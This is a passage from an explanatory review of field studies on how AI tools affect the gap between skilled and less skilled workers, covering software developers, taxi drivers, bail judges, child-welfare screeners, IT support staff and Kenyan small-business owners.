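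The average gain has a standard error of 10.3 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 46%. The journal version of *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* also reports that results varied across the three experiments. Differences between groups are even harder to estimate. If the developers were split into two equal halves with similarly noisy results, the gains of the two halves would have to differ by about 40 percentage points to rule out chance at the usual 5% level. This is only a rough guide, because the actual comparison by experience may be more or less noisy, but it is a reason to trust the direction of the result more than its size.

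Counting tasks can also misstate productivity, a concern that researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, raised about several field studies of this kind. These studies count output in units such as pull requests, the packages of code changes that developers submit for review, so a developer who splits the same work into smaller packages will appear more productive. If AI encourages junior developers to do this more than senior ones, the juniors will appear to be catching up even if they aren't.

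### Experienced developers on familiar code

To avoid this problem, METR's researchers defined each task before deciding whether the developer could use AI on it. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

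Over 246 tasks, developers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. This mistaken belief helps explain why they kept using AI although they didn't have to. They spent less time writing code and looking things up, but more time writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking those answers. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions.

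Everyone in the trial was an expert, so it can't measure a skill gap, but it does compare tasks the developers knew well with tasks they knew less well. In the later part of the trial, developers rated how familiar each task was before the coin flip. AI slowed them down more on tasks where they rated themselves close to expert, and on tasks they could do from memory. One developer using Git hooks for the first time estimated that the job would have taken three more hours without AI. Becker and colleagues warn that the trial was too small to support firm conclusions about such subgroups, but the pattern matches the one in customer support, where agents gained most on problems they had rarely seen.

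This result seems to conflict with the Google evaluation described earlier, in which more experienced developers benefited more. Both results could be right, because they concern different kinds of experience. Someone who has programmed for many years may be better at spotting mistakes in AI-generated code. Someone who has spent years on one project also knows things about it that nobody wrote down, such as why an odd-looking line has to stay, and an AI without that knowledge is less useful to them.

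The 19% slowdown no longer describes AI tools accurately. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with 57 developers, including 10 from the first. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of both trials.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
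| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later estimates point to a speed-up, though neither rules out zero, and they are probably too small. METR (2026) reports that some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One participant avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it. The trial therefore missed many of the developers and tasks that AI would have helped most. METR also offered $50 an hour instead of the original $150, which may have put people off. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

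This kind of self-selection makes it especially hard to study the skill gap. A trial without the most enthusiastic users will make AI look more equalising than it is if those users are also the most skilled, and less equalising if they are the least skilled. TFD's reanalysis of the second trial, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a large time saving. Developers may therefore have some sense of where AI will help, even though those in the first trial were wrong about its average effect.

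METR has since tried other methods. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR doubts that the gains were this large. Its own staff, who knew how wrong developers had been in the first trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

The most recent trial compares two AI models rather than AI with no AI, which avoids the problem of people being reluctant to work without it. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave participants eight hours to speed up a program that trains a language model. Those who used Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with the older Claude Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This result doesn't show whether better models help experts more than novices. To test that, researchers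 would need to sort participants by skill before assigning the models.

### Product developers at Procter & Gamble

Product development is less repetitive than customer support, and it usually needs people with different kinds of training. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2025) report an experiment on product development at the household goods company Procter & Gamble. The version published in 2026 covers 791 employees from two groups, research and development and commercial roles. They spent a day on real problems from their own parts of the business, and the best proposals went to senior managers. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Each pair had one person from each group.

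People who worked alone with AI produced proposals about as good as those of pairs without it. Without AI, research staff tended to suggest technical solutions and commercial staff commercial ones, but both groups produced more balanced proposals with it. *The Cybernetic Teammate* reports that employees with little experience of product development could use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge that a colleague might otherwise have filled.

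This suggests that a newcomer with AI can do some of what normally takes an experienced colleague. The skill gap may still not close, because the experienced colleague can use AI too and may gain just as much. Similarly, the support agents who had an assistant and two months' experience matched agents with six months' experience who had no assistant. In that study, however, separate estimates show that the assistant did not raise the most experienced agents' output, so the gap did narrow.

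At Procter & Gamble, AI seems to have raised the quality of ideas across the whole range, leaving the spread about as wide as before. It improved the ideas people came up with more than their ability to pick the best ones. In the terms of Agrawal and colleagues' model, the AI supplied some of the skill needed to produce a proposal, but people still had to judge for themselves which proposals to pursue. If AI gives everyone more good ideas to choose from, people who choose well may benefit most.

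The experiment used real problems and gave people a professional reason to do well, but it lasted a day. In length it was closer to the set-task experiments than to a rollout, and it was too short to show whether newcomers became better at product development.

### Who stays and who gets the credit

Rollouts can show how people's habits change over months, which an experiment lasting an afternoon would miss. Support agents with more than a year's experience were more sceptical of the assistant at first, following 30% of its suggestions, compared with 37% for those who had been there less than three months. Within five months, the two groups followed its suggestions equally often.

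But the work in the support study was narrow and repetitive. Two topics made up half of all chats, and 16 made up more than 90%. The product was fairly stable, so past solutions usually still worked. Brynjolfsson and colleagues caution that an assistant trained on old conversations could promote outdated practices where products change quickly. Customers also brought the problems to the agents, so the study offers little evidence about jobs where people must decide what to work on.

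Introducing an assistant can also change who stays in the job. Among agents with less than six months' experience, access to the assistant was associated with a fall of about 10 percentage points in the share who left, from a base of 25%. One reason may be that customers became politer and asked to speak to a manager about a quarter less often. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on output, because the company may have given access to people it expected to stay. If the effect is real, the call centre would keep more beginners, so output could stay just as unequal across the whole staff even while each beginner improves.

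The measured gap also leaves out what the best agents contribute to the assistant. Suppose the assistant helps 500 weaker agents each resolve 0.5 more problems an hour, and one top agent's past chats account for 1% of the total gain. Those chats would account for 2.5 extra problems an hour, as many as the average agent resolves with the assistant. Under the company's usual measures, the weaker agents would get credit for all of them.

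The assistant could affect agents' pay. Managers estimated that 20% to 40% of an agent's earnings came from bonuses for meeting targets, such as the number of chats handled per hour. They thought it might have raised these bonuses temporarily, but said firms commonly raise targets when too many people meet them. A top agent whose output hasn't changed could then earn less, partly because of a tool trained on that agent's own work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest firms may need to pay people for contributing to the training data. One manager told them that some call centres already have their best agents review the assistant's suggestions and write better ones.

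The assistant may also depend on incentives for the best agents to keep working out their own solutions. These agents followed its suggestions more often over time, although this slightly lowered the quality of their chats. If they stop devising solutions, later versions will have fewer new ones to learn from. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of this during the study, as agents who received later versions gained about as much in their first month as those who received earlier ones. But the rollout lasted only months, and a model could keep drawing on good solutions from before its arrival for much longer.

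## Prediction tools in daily professional use

A prediction tool's effect on the skill gap depends on who follows it, who overrides it and whose overrides are right. Records of everyday decisions can help answer these questions because they cover thousands of real cases, but they rarely show what would have happened if someone had decided differently.

### A demand forecast for taxi drivers

Taxi drivers in Yokohama, Japan, spend more than half their working time looking for customers. In December 2019 a technology company gave more than 500 of them free use of AI Navi, a tool that predicts demand and suggests a route likely to lead to a passenger. Drivers could turn it on or off. Kanazawa, Kawaguchi and colleagues analysed 62,309 searches for customers by 520 drivers in *AI, Skill, and Productivity* (2022), since published in *Management Science* (2026).

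The researchers compared each driver's searches with the tool to the same driver's searches without it, adjusting for the district, date and hour, and found that the tool cut search time by about 5%. The raw averages, 15.6 minutes with the tool on and 11.7 minutes with it off, are misleading because drivers tended to turn it on when customers were scarce.

A driver might still have turned the tool on in response to something the data missed, such as an unusually empty street. As a check, the researchers used the place where the previous passenger got out, because drivers don't choose that place and they turned the tool on sooner when it was in an unfamiliar district. This gave a similar result.

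The researchers measured skill by how quickly each driver had found customers in the previous two months, allowing for place and time.

| Drivers | Change in search time with the tool |
|---|---|
| Least skilled third | −7.4% |
| Middle third | −6.1% |
| Most skilled third | About zero |

The least skilled third of drivers took about 67% longer than the most skilled third to find a customer without the tool, and about 55% longer with it. The tool closed 14% of the gap on the logarithmic scale that Kanazawa and colleagues used. Regression to the mean can't easily explain the narrowing, because a driver whose luck improved in December would have found customers faster both with and without the tool.

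The gap may have stayed large because forecasting demand is only part of the skill. Good drivers also stop at the front of the queue at a red light, where people can see them, and avoid driving just behind another empty taxi. The most skilled drivers probably gained nothing because they already knew where to find customers. Ignoring the advice doesn't explain it, since the more skilled half of drivers followed the suggested routes about as often as the less skilled half (64% and 62% of the time).

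Only about 6% of the city's taxi drivers had the tool. If all of them had it, they might go to the same streets and compete for passengers, which would reduce the gain.

### The drivers who left it off

Drivers had the tool on in 5% of their searches, and 61% of drivers never tried it. The less skilled half used it in 5.2% of searches and the more skilled half in 4.8%.

The 14% figure therefore applies to the gap only while the tool is on. If the least skilled third used it in about 5% of their searches, and those searches were 7.4% shorter as a result, their average search time fell by about 0.4%, which would close less than 1% of the gap.

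Nearly half of the drivers who never tried the tool were in the less skilled half, and so had the most to gain. Drivers earn a percentage of their fares, so they also had a reason to care about the gain. Kanazawa and colleagues suggest that the benefit was too small to notice. The tool saved just under a minute per search, and search times vary so much that a driver would need many searches to detect the difference. University of Tokyo's *AI narrows the productivity gap* (2025) reports another of their suggestions, that some drivers are reluctant to adopt new technology. The records aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

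### Bail judges who override a risk score

Ignoring a prediction tool can do more harm in some jobs than in others. A driver may lose a minute by ignoring a suggested route, while a judge who ignores a risk score may jail someone who would have caused no trouble or release someone who goes on to commit a crime.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 62 bail judges in a large American city. For each defendant, the judges saw an algorithm's risk scores and its recommendation to release or detain the person before trial. By law, they could consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest. They could override the algorithm for any reason, and did so in 18% of 37,855 cases. They overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain.

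It is hard to tell whether these overrides helped, because a defendant in jail can't miss court or commit a crime outside. If a judge detained someone the algorithm would have released, the records don't show whether the algorithm was right. Angelova and colleagues dealt with this problem in three steps:

1. They held the release rate constant. For example, they compared a judge who released 80% of defendants with an algorithm that releases the 80% with the lowest risk scores. A lenient judge therefore doesn't look less accurate merely for releasing more people.
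2. They estimated how much misconduct there would be if everyone below a given risk score went free. The court assigns judges to cases more or less at random within each shift, so judges see similar defendants but release different shares of them. The researchers plotted each judge's misconduct rate against the share released, drew a line through the points and extended it to 100%.
3. They repeated this for other risk scores, which gave them a misconduct rate for the algorithm at every judge's release rate.

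On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm at the same release rates. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Some 69% of the judges did worse than if they had picked defendants at random. Angelova and colleagues report the same 90/10 split in the version for the *Review of Economic Studies*.

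The estimated 10 per cent of judges who beat the algorithm amounts to about six of the 62. The estimate has a standard error of 6.1 percentage points, so the true share could be anywhere from close to zero to about a fifth.

The judges also appear to have often detained the wrong people. They released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released committed misconduct. Angelova and colleagues estimate that the rate would have been 14.7% if the judges had released everyone. This implies that only about 9% of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct if released, though the margin of error is wide.

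How often judges overrode the algorithm didn't predict how well they did so, and neither did their years of experience, gender, race or political affiliation. The only clear predictor was a background in law enforcement. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the judges who were better at overriding the algorithm.

The better judges seem to have known which extra information mattered. In a survey, they gave more weight than the weaker judges to a defendant's mental health, drug use and financial resources, none of which the algorithm used. The weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. They also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

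The study compares judges' decisions with an algorithm's, not the decisions of judges who had an algorithm with those of judges who didn't, so it can't show whether the algorithm narrowed the gap between judges. But a gap remained. The misconduct rate was 6.6 percentage points higher for judges at the 90th percentile than for judges at the 10th. Some of that difference is due to chance, but judges who did well in their earlier cases also tended to do well in later ones.

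### New and long-serving staff on a child-abuse hotline

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline staff decide whether a report of possible child neglect needs an investigation. They can look up the family's history in the county's records, which contain hundreds of pieces of data. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes a tool the county introduced that condenses these data into one risk score from 1 to 20.

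*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) compared 11 senior screeners, who had done the job before the tool was introduced, with 16 junior screeners, who started afterwards, and 49 temporary staff. For otherwise similar reports, each extra point on the tool's score raised the chance of an investigation by 0.8 percentage points among senior screeners and 1.1 among junior ones. Moving from the lowest score to the highest would therefore raise the chance by about 15 percentage points for a senior screener and 21 for a junior one.

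Senior screeners also ordered more investigations than junior screeners at the same score. The gap was roughly 6 percentage points at a score of 13, which is about average. Supervisors sometimes gave complex cases to experienced staff, which could explain part of the gap.

Temporary staff followed the score less closely than junior screeners did and about as closely as senior ones, so people with less experience do not always rely more on a tool. Cheng and Chouldechova suggest that temporary staff may have used the tool too rarely to rely on it.

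Until February 2019, a software fault caused the tool to miscalculate many scores, usually making them too low. Screeners didn't know about the fault but could see the correct records. They were about 12 percentage points more likely to order an investigation when a score was too low than when the same score was correct. Junior screeners compensated for the errors about as much as senior ones, so their closer agreement with the tool didn't seem to come from greater automation bias.

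An average can also hide how people use a score. For *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (2026), Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues read transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they often said it overemphasized the family's past.

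None of this shows whether junior or senior screeners made better decisions. Cheng and Chouldechova had no reliable data on which children later came to harm, and they caution that they studied patterns in decisions rather than their quality.

### Why agreement is not accuracy

Suppose a tool chooses between two options, such as release or detain, and is right in 80 of 100 cases. A professional who overrides it either corrects a mistake or replaces a right answer with a wrong one. Three professionals use the tool differently.

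| Professional | Overrides | Mistakes corrected | Right answers spoiled | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides well | 18 | 12 | 6 | 86% |
| Overrides badly | 18 | 4 | 14 | 70% |
| Always follows the tool | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80% |

The two who override the tool agree with it equally often, but their accuracy differs by 16 percentage points. An employer who monitored only agreement would rank them equally, and below the person who never overrides the tool.

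People can also agree with a tool more often without becoming more accurate. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain people. Their decisions returned to normal soon after it, and misconduct rates changed little.

One reason may be that following a recommendation protects the judge, whether or not the judge believes the algorithm is accurate. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases in which judges did and didn't receive a recommendation. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. Albright's explanation is that recommendations change the consequences a judge faces for certain decisions. For example, if a released defendant commits a crime,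 a judge who followed the recommendation can point to it.

The reverse can happen too. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial at an American child-protection agency, where teams of social workers could see a risk score for some reported families but not for others. Hospital visits for injuries were 29% lower among children whose scores the teams could see. Yet the teams didn't investigate more families overall when they had the score, or investigate high-scoring children more often.

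Grimon and Mills think the score helped by saving the teams from having to piece together a family's history. In their notes, the teams paid more attention to new details from the call and to which adult had custody, which the score left out. A researcher who looked only at whether investigations followed the score would have missed the benefit. Because the teams made decisions together, the trial can't show whether weaker social workers gained more than stronger ones.

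### Experience brings ability and aversion

Experienced workers should be better at spotting a tool's mistakes, but they may also be less willing to take its advice. In *Algorithm-Augmented Work and Domain Experience*, Allen and Choudhury studied these opposing effects with 153 IT support workers at a large Indian technology company. The workers handled requests for help, such as password resets. The tool suggested which of the company's more than 7,000 sets of instructions to use, and carried out the instructions once the worker approved them.

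Each worker had four hours to solve eight requests, usually four different ones, each done once by hand and once with the tool. The tool's top suggestion was right about 90% of the time, but workers solved 70% of requests with it and 68% by hand, a difference that could easily be chance. Results differed greatly by workers' experience. Allen and Choudhury also compared the two methods using only each worker's first attempt at a request, because a request might have been easier the second time.

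| Years of IT experience | Effect of the tool on requests solved, in points | Effect on first attempts only |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 | −21 | −29 |
| Over 3, up to 6 | +16 | −1 |
| Over 6, up to 9 | +20 | +21 |
| Over 9 | −5 | +5 |

The tool made the least experienced workers do worse and didn't clearly help or harm the most experienced. Workers with six to nine years' experience gained on both measures. Those with three to six years also gained, but the gain disappears on first attempts, so the evidence for it is weaker.

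Both the newest and the most experienced workers often set a request aside when the tool had given them the right answer, but apparently for different reasons. The newest workers tended to set aside harder requests, and said in interviews that they couldn't tell whether the suggestion was right. The most experienced workers set aside both easy and hard requests. They said they understood how the company's systems fitted together, and would be held responsible if an automated fix brought down an important server. When workers did act on a suggestion, their success rate rose with experience.

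In the model of right and wrong advice, a good tool can widen the skill gap if novices reject too many of its correct answers, which seems to have happened here. Without the tool, success rose only slightly with experience, and that could be chance, but the newest workers fell well behind those in mid-career when they used it. The most experienced workers didn't pull further ahead, because they also rejected good advice.

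The experiment probably exaggerates the harm to new workers. Requests that workers set aside were counted as failures, whereas in normal work someone would later have solved them by hand. Workers also didn't know how accurate the tool was and had only four hours to find out. Allen and Choudhury suggest telling new staff how often the tool is right and reducing the consequences they face for accepting a wrong suggestion.

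Years of experience bring both practice at a task and seniority in the organisation, which can have opposite effects. Wang, Gao and Agarwal (2023) separated the two in *Friend or Foe?*, a field study of medical chart coding, in which workers turn patients' records into standard codes. Workers with more practice at the specific task gained more from an AI tool, but senior workers gained less than junior ones. The researchers attribute this smaller gain to senior workers' lower trust in the tool, which they link to broader responsibilities. This explanation fits what the IT workers said about having to answer for mistakes. If it is right, experts' apparent dislike of algorithms may come partly from their position rather than their expertise.

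### How discretion can keep a gap open

When people are free to override a tool, the more able person doesn't always perform better. If a tool is right in 80 of 100 cases, an expert who corrects 6 of its mistakes but changes 12 right answers to wrong ones will score 74%, while a novice who accepts every answer will score 80%.

Requiring everyone to follow the tool would close the gap, but it would also remove whatever the best people add. Among the bail judges, this requirement would improve the decisions of about 90% and worsen those of the rest. Angelova and colleagues conclude that no single rule on overriding the tool suits everyone, and that the least skilled may need tighter limits than the most skilled.

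It is hard to know who belongs in which group. Among the judges, neither years of service nor the number of overrides showed this. Even with an average of about 600 cases per judge, the estimates were generally too imprecise to show reliably how well any one judge had done. An IT department could find out more easily because it learns whether each problem has been solved, whereas a court never learns what a detained defendant would have done if released.

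## Field trials on open-ended work

Shop owners and farmers have to decide which problems to work on, and usually can't look up the right answer. An adviser can suggest a discount, a new product or a delivery service, but the owner has to choose one and pay for it. In a trial with small businesses in Kenya, access to an AI assistant seems to have helped the stronger ones and harmed the weaker ones. Two earlier trials with sales agents found that the weakest staff gained little, for different reasons.

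### 640 businesses in Kenya

Otis, Clarke and colleagues studied 640 small-business owners in 2023 for *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, since published in *Management Science*. They recruited them through Facebook advertisements that didn't mention AI. The typical owner was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for about a year. The owners ran clothes shops, food stalls, poultry farms and internet cafés, and their profits averaged about 19,550 shillings (roughly $120) a month.

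The researchers gave 322 randomly chosen owners a GPT-4 assistant on WhatsApp. They had instructed it to act as a mentor to Kenyan entrepreneurs with limited resources and to avoid expensive or high-tech ideas. It answered each question with three to five suggestions, and the owner could type a number to learn more about one. The researchers warned owners that the advice might be wrong and encouraged them to describe their situation in detail.

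The other 318 owners got links to business guides from the International Labour Organization. Earlier research had found that people rarely use such guides, and only one owner in the study mentioned them when describing changes to the business. The guides therefore served as a placebo. Both groups received help and regular reminders to use it, so both had similar reasons to think about their business and to report good news to the researchers.

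Over the next two months, Otis and colleagues surveyed the owners four times about their revenue and profit in the past week and month. They combined the answers into one index and adjusted for each business's earlier performance. They also compared the weaker half of owners, judged by earlier results, with the stronger half, a comparison they had registered in advance.

On average, the assistant made no detectable difference. Monthly profit after the rollout averaged 25,987 shillings with the assistant and 25,699 without it. But *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the published version, reports that the weaker half of owners did nearly 10% worse because of the assistant, while the stronger half may have done over 15% better. These percentages compare owners with similar owners in the control group, so they don't mean the weaker businesses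 shrank. The control group also means that regression to the mean can't explain the split.

### How certain the estimates are

The effects and intervals in this table come from a 2024 draft by Otis and colleagues. The p-values come from the published version and are corrected for testing several hypotheses.

| | Effect in SD | 95% interval | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All owners | +0.05 | −0.06 to 0.16 | 0.32 |
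| Weaker half | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 | 0.02 |
| Stronger half | +0.19 | −0.02 to 0.38 | 0.09 |
| Difference between the halves | 0.27 | 0.06 to 0.48 | 0.02 |

(The draft has a minus sign before the 0.06, but this must be a misprint, given the draft's p-value of 0.013.)

It is fairly likely that the assistant widened the gap between strong and weak businesses, but less clear that it made strong businesses more profitable, because a few very profitable businesses make the average noisy. The evidence that weak businesses lost is stronger than the evidence that strong ones gained.

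The estimated difference has shrunk across versions of *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, from 0.27 SD in the 2024 draft to nearly 0.25 in a later preprint and "over 0.20" in the published abstract. The results were weakest when the researchers used a scale similar to a logarithm, which measures proportional changes. They consider that scale inappropriate because it gives too much weight to businesses that reported almost no revenue or profit. The objection is reasonable, but the result still depends somewhat on the unit.

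Each half of the sample contained only about 160 owners with the assistant and 160 without, and monthly profit varied so much that its standard deviation exceeded its mean. But the researchers registered three comparisons, by earlier performance, gender and previous use of ChatGPT, which limited the scope for picking out a subgroup that differed only by chance. Only the comparison by earlier performance showed a difference. A separate analysis used machine learning to predict who would benefit, and these were also disproportionately owners who had already been doing well.

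### The same advice but different changes

Strong owners might have asked better questions, received better advice, or made better use of similar advice. Otis and colleagues had the full text of the conversations, so they could look at each possibility.

The weaker half of owners sent a median of 9 messages and the stronger half sent 8, on similar topics. The researchers also trained a model to predict from an owner's questions whether the business was weak or strong. It was right 49% of the time, whereas always choosing the more common group would have been right 52% of the time. The same test on the assistant's answers gave 48%. The margin of error was about 8 points either way, so the tests could have missed small differences in the quality of questions or advice.

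The weaker owners did not ignore the advice. Words in the assistant's answers were more likely to appear later in an owner's description of changes to the business, even if the owner hadn't used them in a question. This was true of both halves, though the link was slightly closer among the strong owners.

The two halves did make different changes. With the assistant, weaker owners were about 12 percentage points more likely to mention discounts or advertising. Stronger owners were about 10 points more likely to mention the assistant, and they used more words that few other owners used, such as "detergent" or "headphones", which suggests they made more specific changes. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, the researchers' article in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, gives the examples of a café owner who began renting out gaming accessories and a car wash owner who introduced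 a new detergent and sold cold sodas to waiting customers.

Generic advice to cut prices can backfire. Suppose a shop sells 100 units of an item a month, buying each for 70 shillings and selling it for 100, for a profit of 3,000. The owner cuts the price to 90 and sales rise to 120 units. The shop looks busier and revenue rises by 8%, but profit falls to 2,400. If sales had risen by less than 11%, revenue would have fallen too. For another shop that buys the item for 30, the same discount and extra sales would raise profit from 7,000 to 7,200. An owner therefore has to know the shop's margin to judge whether the advice is good.

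### Is poor judgement the cause?

Otis and colleagues conclude that strong owners were better at picking out and carrying out the useful suggestions. The figures on discounts and advertising support this less clearly than they seem to. These are the approximate shares of owners who mentioned either one:

| | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker half | 41% | 53% |
| Stronger half | 55% | 50% |

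Without the assistant, strong owners mentioned discounts and advertising more often than weak ones. The assistant raised the weak owners' rate to about that of the strong owners, so these tactics can't be bad in general. They may have been wrong for the weak owners' businesses, or the owners may have carried them out badly, but the study didn't measure the effect of any single change.

Money could also explain part of the split. An owner can offer a discount without any savings, but has to buy gaming accessories before renting them out. Some weak owners may have recognised the better idea but been unable to afford it. A small loan might help them more than better judgement would.

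The researchers also developed this explanation after seeing the results. They call their text analysis exploratory, and they found no clear effects on the measures they had registered in advance, such as management practices and innovation. In a draft from February 2024, Otis and colleagues proposed that weak owners did worse because they asked for help with harder problems. They dropped this idea in later versions, where they reported no meaningful differences in the questions owners asked. The current explanation fits the evidence better, but it needs a test in a new trial.

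If it is right, it shows how an assistant can help some people and harm others on the same kind of work. Suppose half of its suggestions would raise profit by 20% and the other half would lower it by 20%. An owner who picks a good one 85% of the time gains 14% on average, and one who does so 25% of the time loses 10%. The earlier model of right and wrong advice gave both users equally accurate tools, but here the accuracy of the advice people act on depends on who is choosing.

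With these numbers, someone who chose at random would break even, so the weak owner must be choosing worse than chance. That could happen if the worst suggestions are also the cheapest and easiest to carry out. Alternatively, most of the suggestions may have been harmful, so that even random choices would lose money.

### Sales agents freed from routine calls

An AI tool can also widen the gap without giving advice. *When and How Artificial Intelligence Augments Employee Creativity* (Temple's Translational Research Center, 2025) describes a trial by Jia, Luo and colleagues at a large call centre that sold credit cards. A chatbot handled the scripted first part of the call, which finds out whether a customer is interested. Human agents then tried to persuade the interested customers.

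The trial covered 3,144 randomly assigned customers and 40 agents. According to Temple's Translational Research Center, agents helped by the chatbot answered 2.33 times as many questions that the script didn't cover, and sales almost doubled. Most of the benefit went to the more skilled agents. In interviews, experts said they used the more demanding conversations to come up with new sales scripts, and their morale improved, while beginners felt overwhelmed.

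Part of this result follows from arithmetic. Suppose agents spend half of an eight-hour day on the script and half on persuasion. A strong agent who makes two sales per hour of persuasion makes eight a day, and a weak one who makes one per hour makes four. If a chatbot takes over the script and the agents spend the whole day on persuasion, they make sixteen and eight. Both have doubled their sales, but the gap has grown from four to eight. In the trial, the skilled agents also seem to have become better at persuasion, which would widen the gap further. However, the trial had only 40 agents, so the comparison by skill is based on very few people.

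The tool did the part of the job that everyone could do by following a script and left agents the part where skill mattered most. But in the call centre studied by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, the assistant helped with the hard part of working out and explaining a solution, and the weakest agents gained most. Both are call centres, so the type of workplace matters less than which part of the job the tool does.

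### An AI coach for sales agents

*Artificial Intelligence Coaches for Sales Agents* (Luo, Qin and colleagues, 2021) reports three randomised experiments on software that analysed sales agents' conversations with customers and gave the agents feedback, a job that human managers normally did. In the first experiment, middle-ranked agents gained most from having the AI coach instead of a manager, while the bottom and top agents gained little. The researchers attribute this to the bottom agents getting more feedback than they could absorb and the top agents being the most averse to taking advice from a machine.

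The AI coach was compared with human managers, so the result shows only that the weakest agents learned little more from the AI than they would have from a manager. They may still have learned something from the AI.

A study that divides people into two halves, as the Kenyan one did, can miss this kind of pattern. Suppose the bottom, middle and top agents make 10, 20 and 30 sales, and coaching adds 1, 5 and 1. The gap between top and bottom stays at 20 sales, but the gap between bottom and middle grows from 10 to 14, and the gap between middle and top shrinks from 10 to 6.

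In the second experiment, bottom-ranked agents improved significantly when the researchers cut the amount of feedback the AI coach gave them. In the third, an AI coach and a human manager together did better than either alone. The software could analyse far more calls than a manager, and the manager could deliver the feedback in a way that agents accepted. Luo and colleagues advise companies to design an AI coach for particular groups of agents instead of giving the whole workforce the same one.

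### A disavowed study of materials scientists

*Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024) reported what looked like the strongest evidence that AI helps the best people most in open-ended work. It described a large company laboratory where an AI tool suggested new materials. The best scientists supposedly almost doubled their output because they could tell which suggestions were worth testing, while the bottom third hardly benefited.

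A doctoral student at MIT wrote the paper, which many economists and journalists cited. In May 2025, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or the research and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. The paper's findings are not evidence, so they do not confirm the Kenyan ones, even though the two are very similar. Any review that still counts it overstates the case that these tools widen the skill gap.

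### Would a newer assistant do the same harm?

An assistant built on a current model should make fewer harmful suggestions than GPT-4 did in 2023, so owners would have less need to tell good advice from bad. If every suggestion were useful, a less able owner could gain by following any of them.

But some of the bad advice may have come from a lack of information about the business. Owners' questions averaged about 14 words, too few to explain a shop's margins, customers and competitors. A newer model would face the same problem unless it asked for those details or could see the accounts. Pricing can also go wrong when no owner is involved. In 2025, Anthropic put its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small vending business, and the model sold goods at a loss and gave some away.

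The trial may also understate the effect of having any AI assistant, because 36% of the owners already used ChatGPT at least once a week. Owners in the control group could have kept asking ChatGPT for advice, so the trial partly compares one assistant with another. However, the researchers reported in a later article that 80% of the owners had never used a generative AI tool, which doesn't fit the 36% figure.

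Two months is also a short time for a business. Some investments lose money at first and pay off later, and an owner who tries a discount and sees profits fall can end the discount. Over a year, the weaker owners might have learned from their mistakes, or they might have run out of money first.

### Coaching and tailored advice as remedies

Nobody has yet shown that a particular remedy would have prevented the losses in Kenya. David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School that there is "some evidence" that adding human coaches can help, but did not name a study. The experiments by Luo and colleagues are direct evidence that simpler feedback helps weak sales agents and that human coaching adds to the benefit of AI coaching. Whether this carries over to shopkeepers is uncertain, because a sales agent has one main task and the employer can see the results.

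Simpler advice would be easy to try. The typical owner who used the Kenyan assistant received 15 suggestions and had to choose among them. An assistant could instead give one suggestion at a time and ask about costs before recommending a discount. But an owner with no alternatives to compare might follow a bad suggestion more readily.

Human coaching is harder to provide on a large scale. Holtz estimates that the assistant costs only a few dollars per person once built, and this low cost is the main reason to use one where business advisers are scarce. The researchers suggest keeping human help for important decisions, along with checklists and warnings about tactics that destroy margins.

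Educate!, an organisation that trains young people in business, is building a tool that combines several of these ideas. Users enter their sales and expenses each day, and the tool calculates their profit, flags missing costs and suggests what to do next. Human advisers take over harder problems. Tracking profit would address the mistake in the price-cut example, because the owner would see profit falling while sales rose. But the tool is a prototype with no trial results yet.

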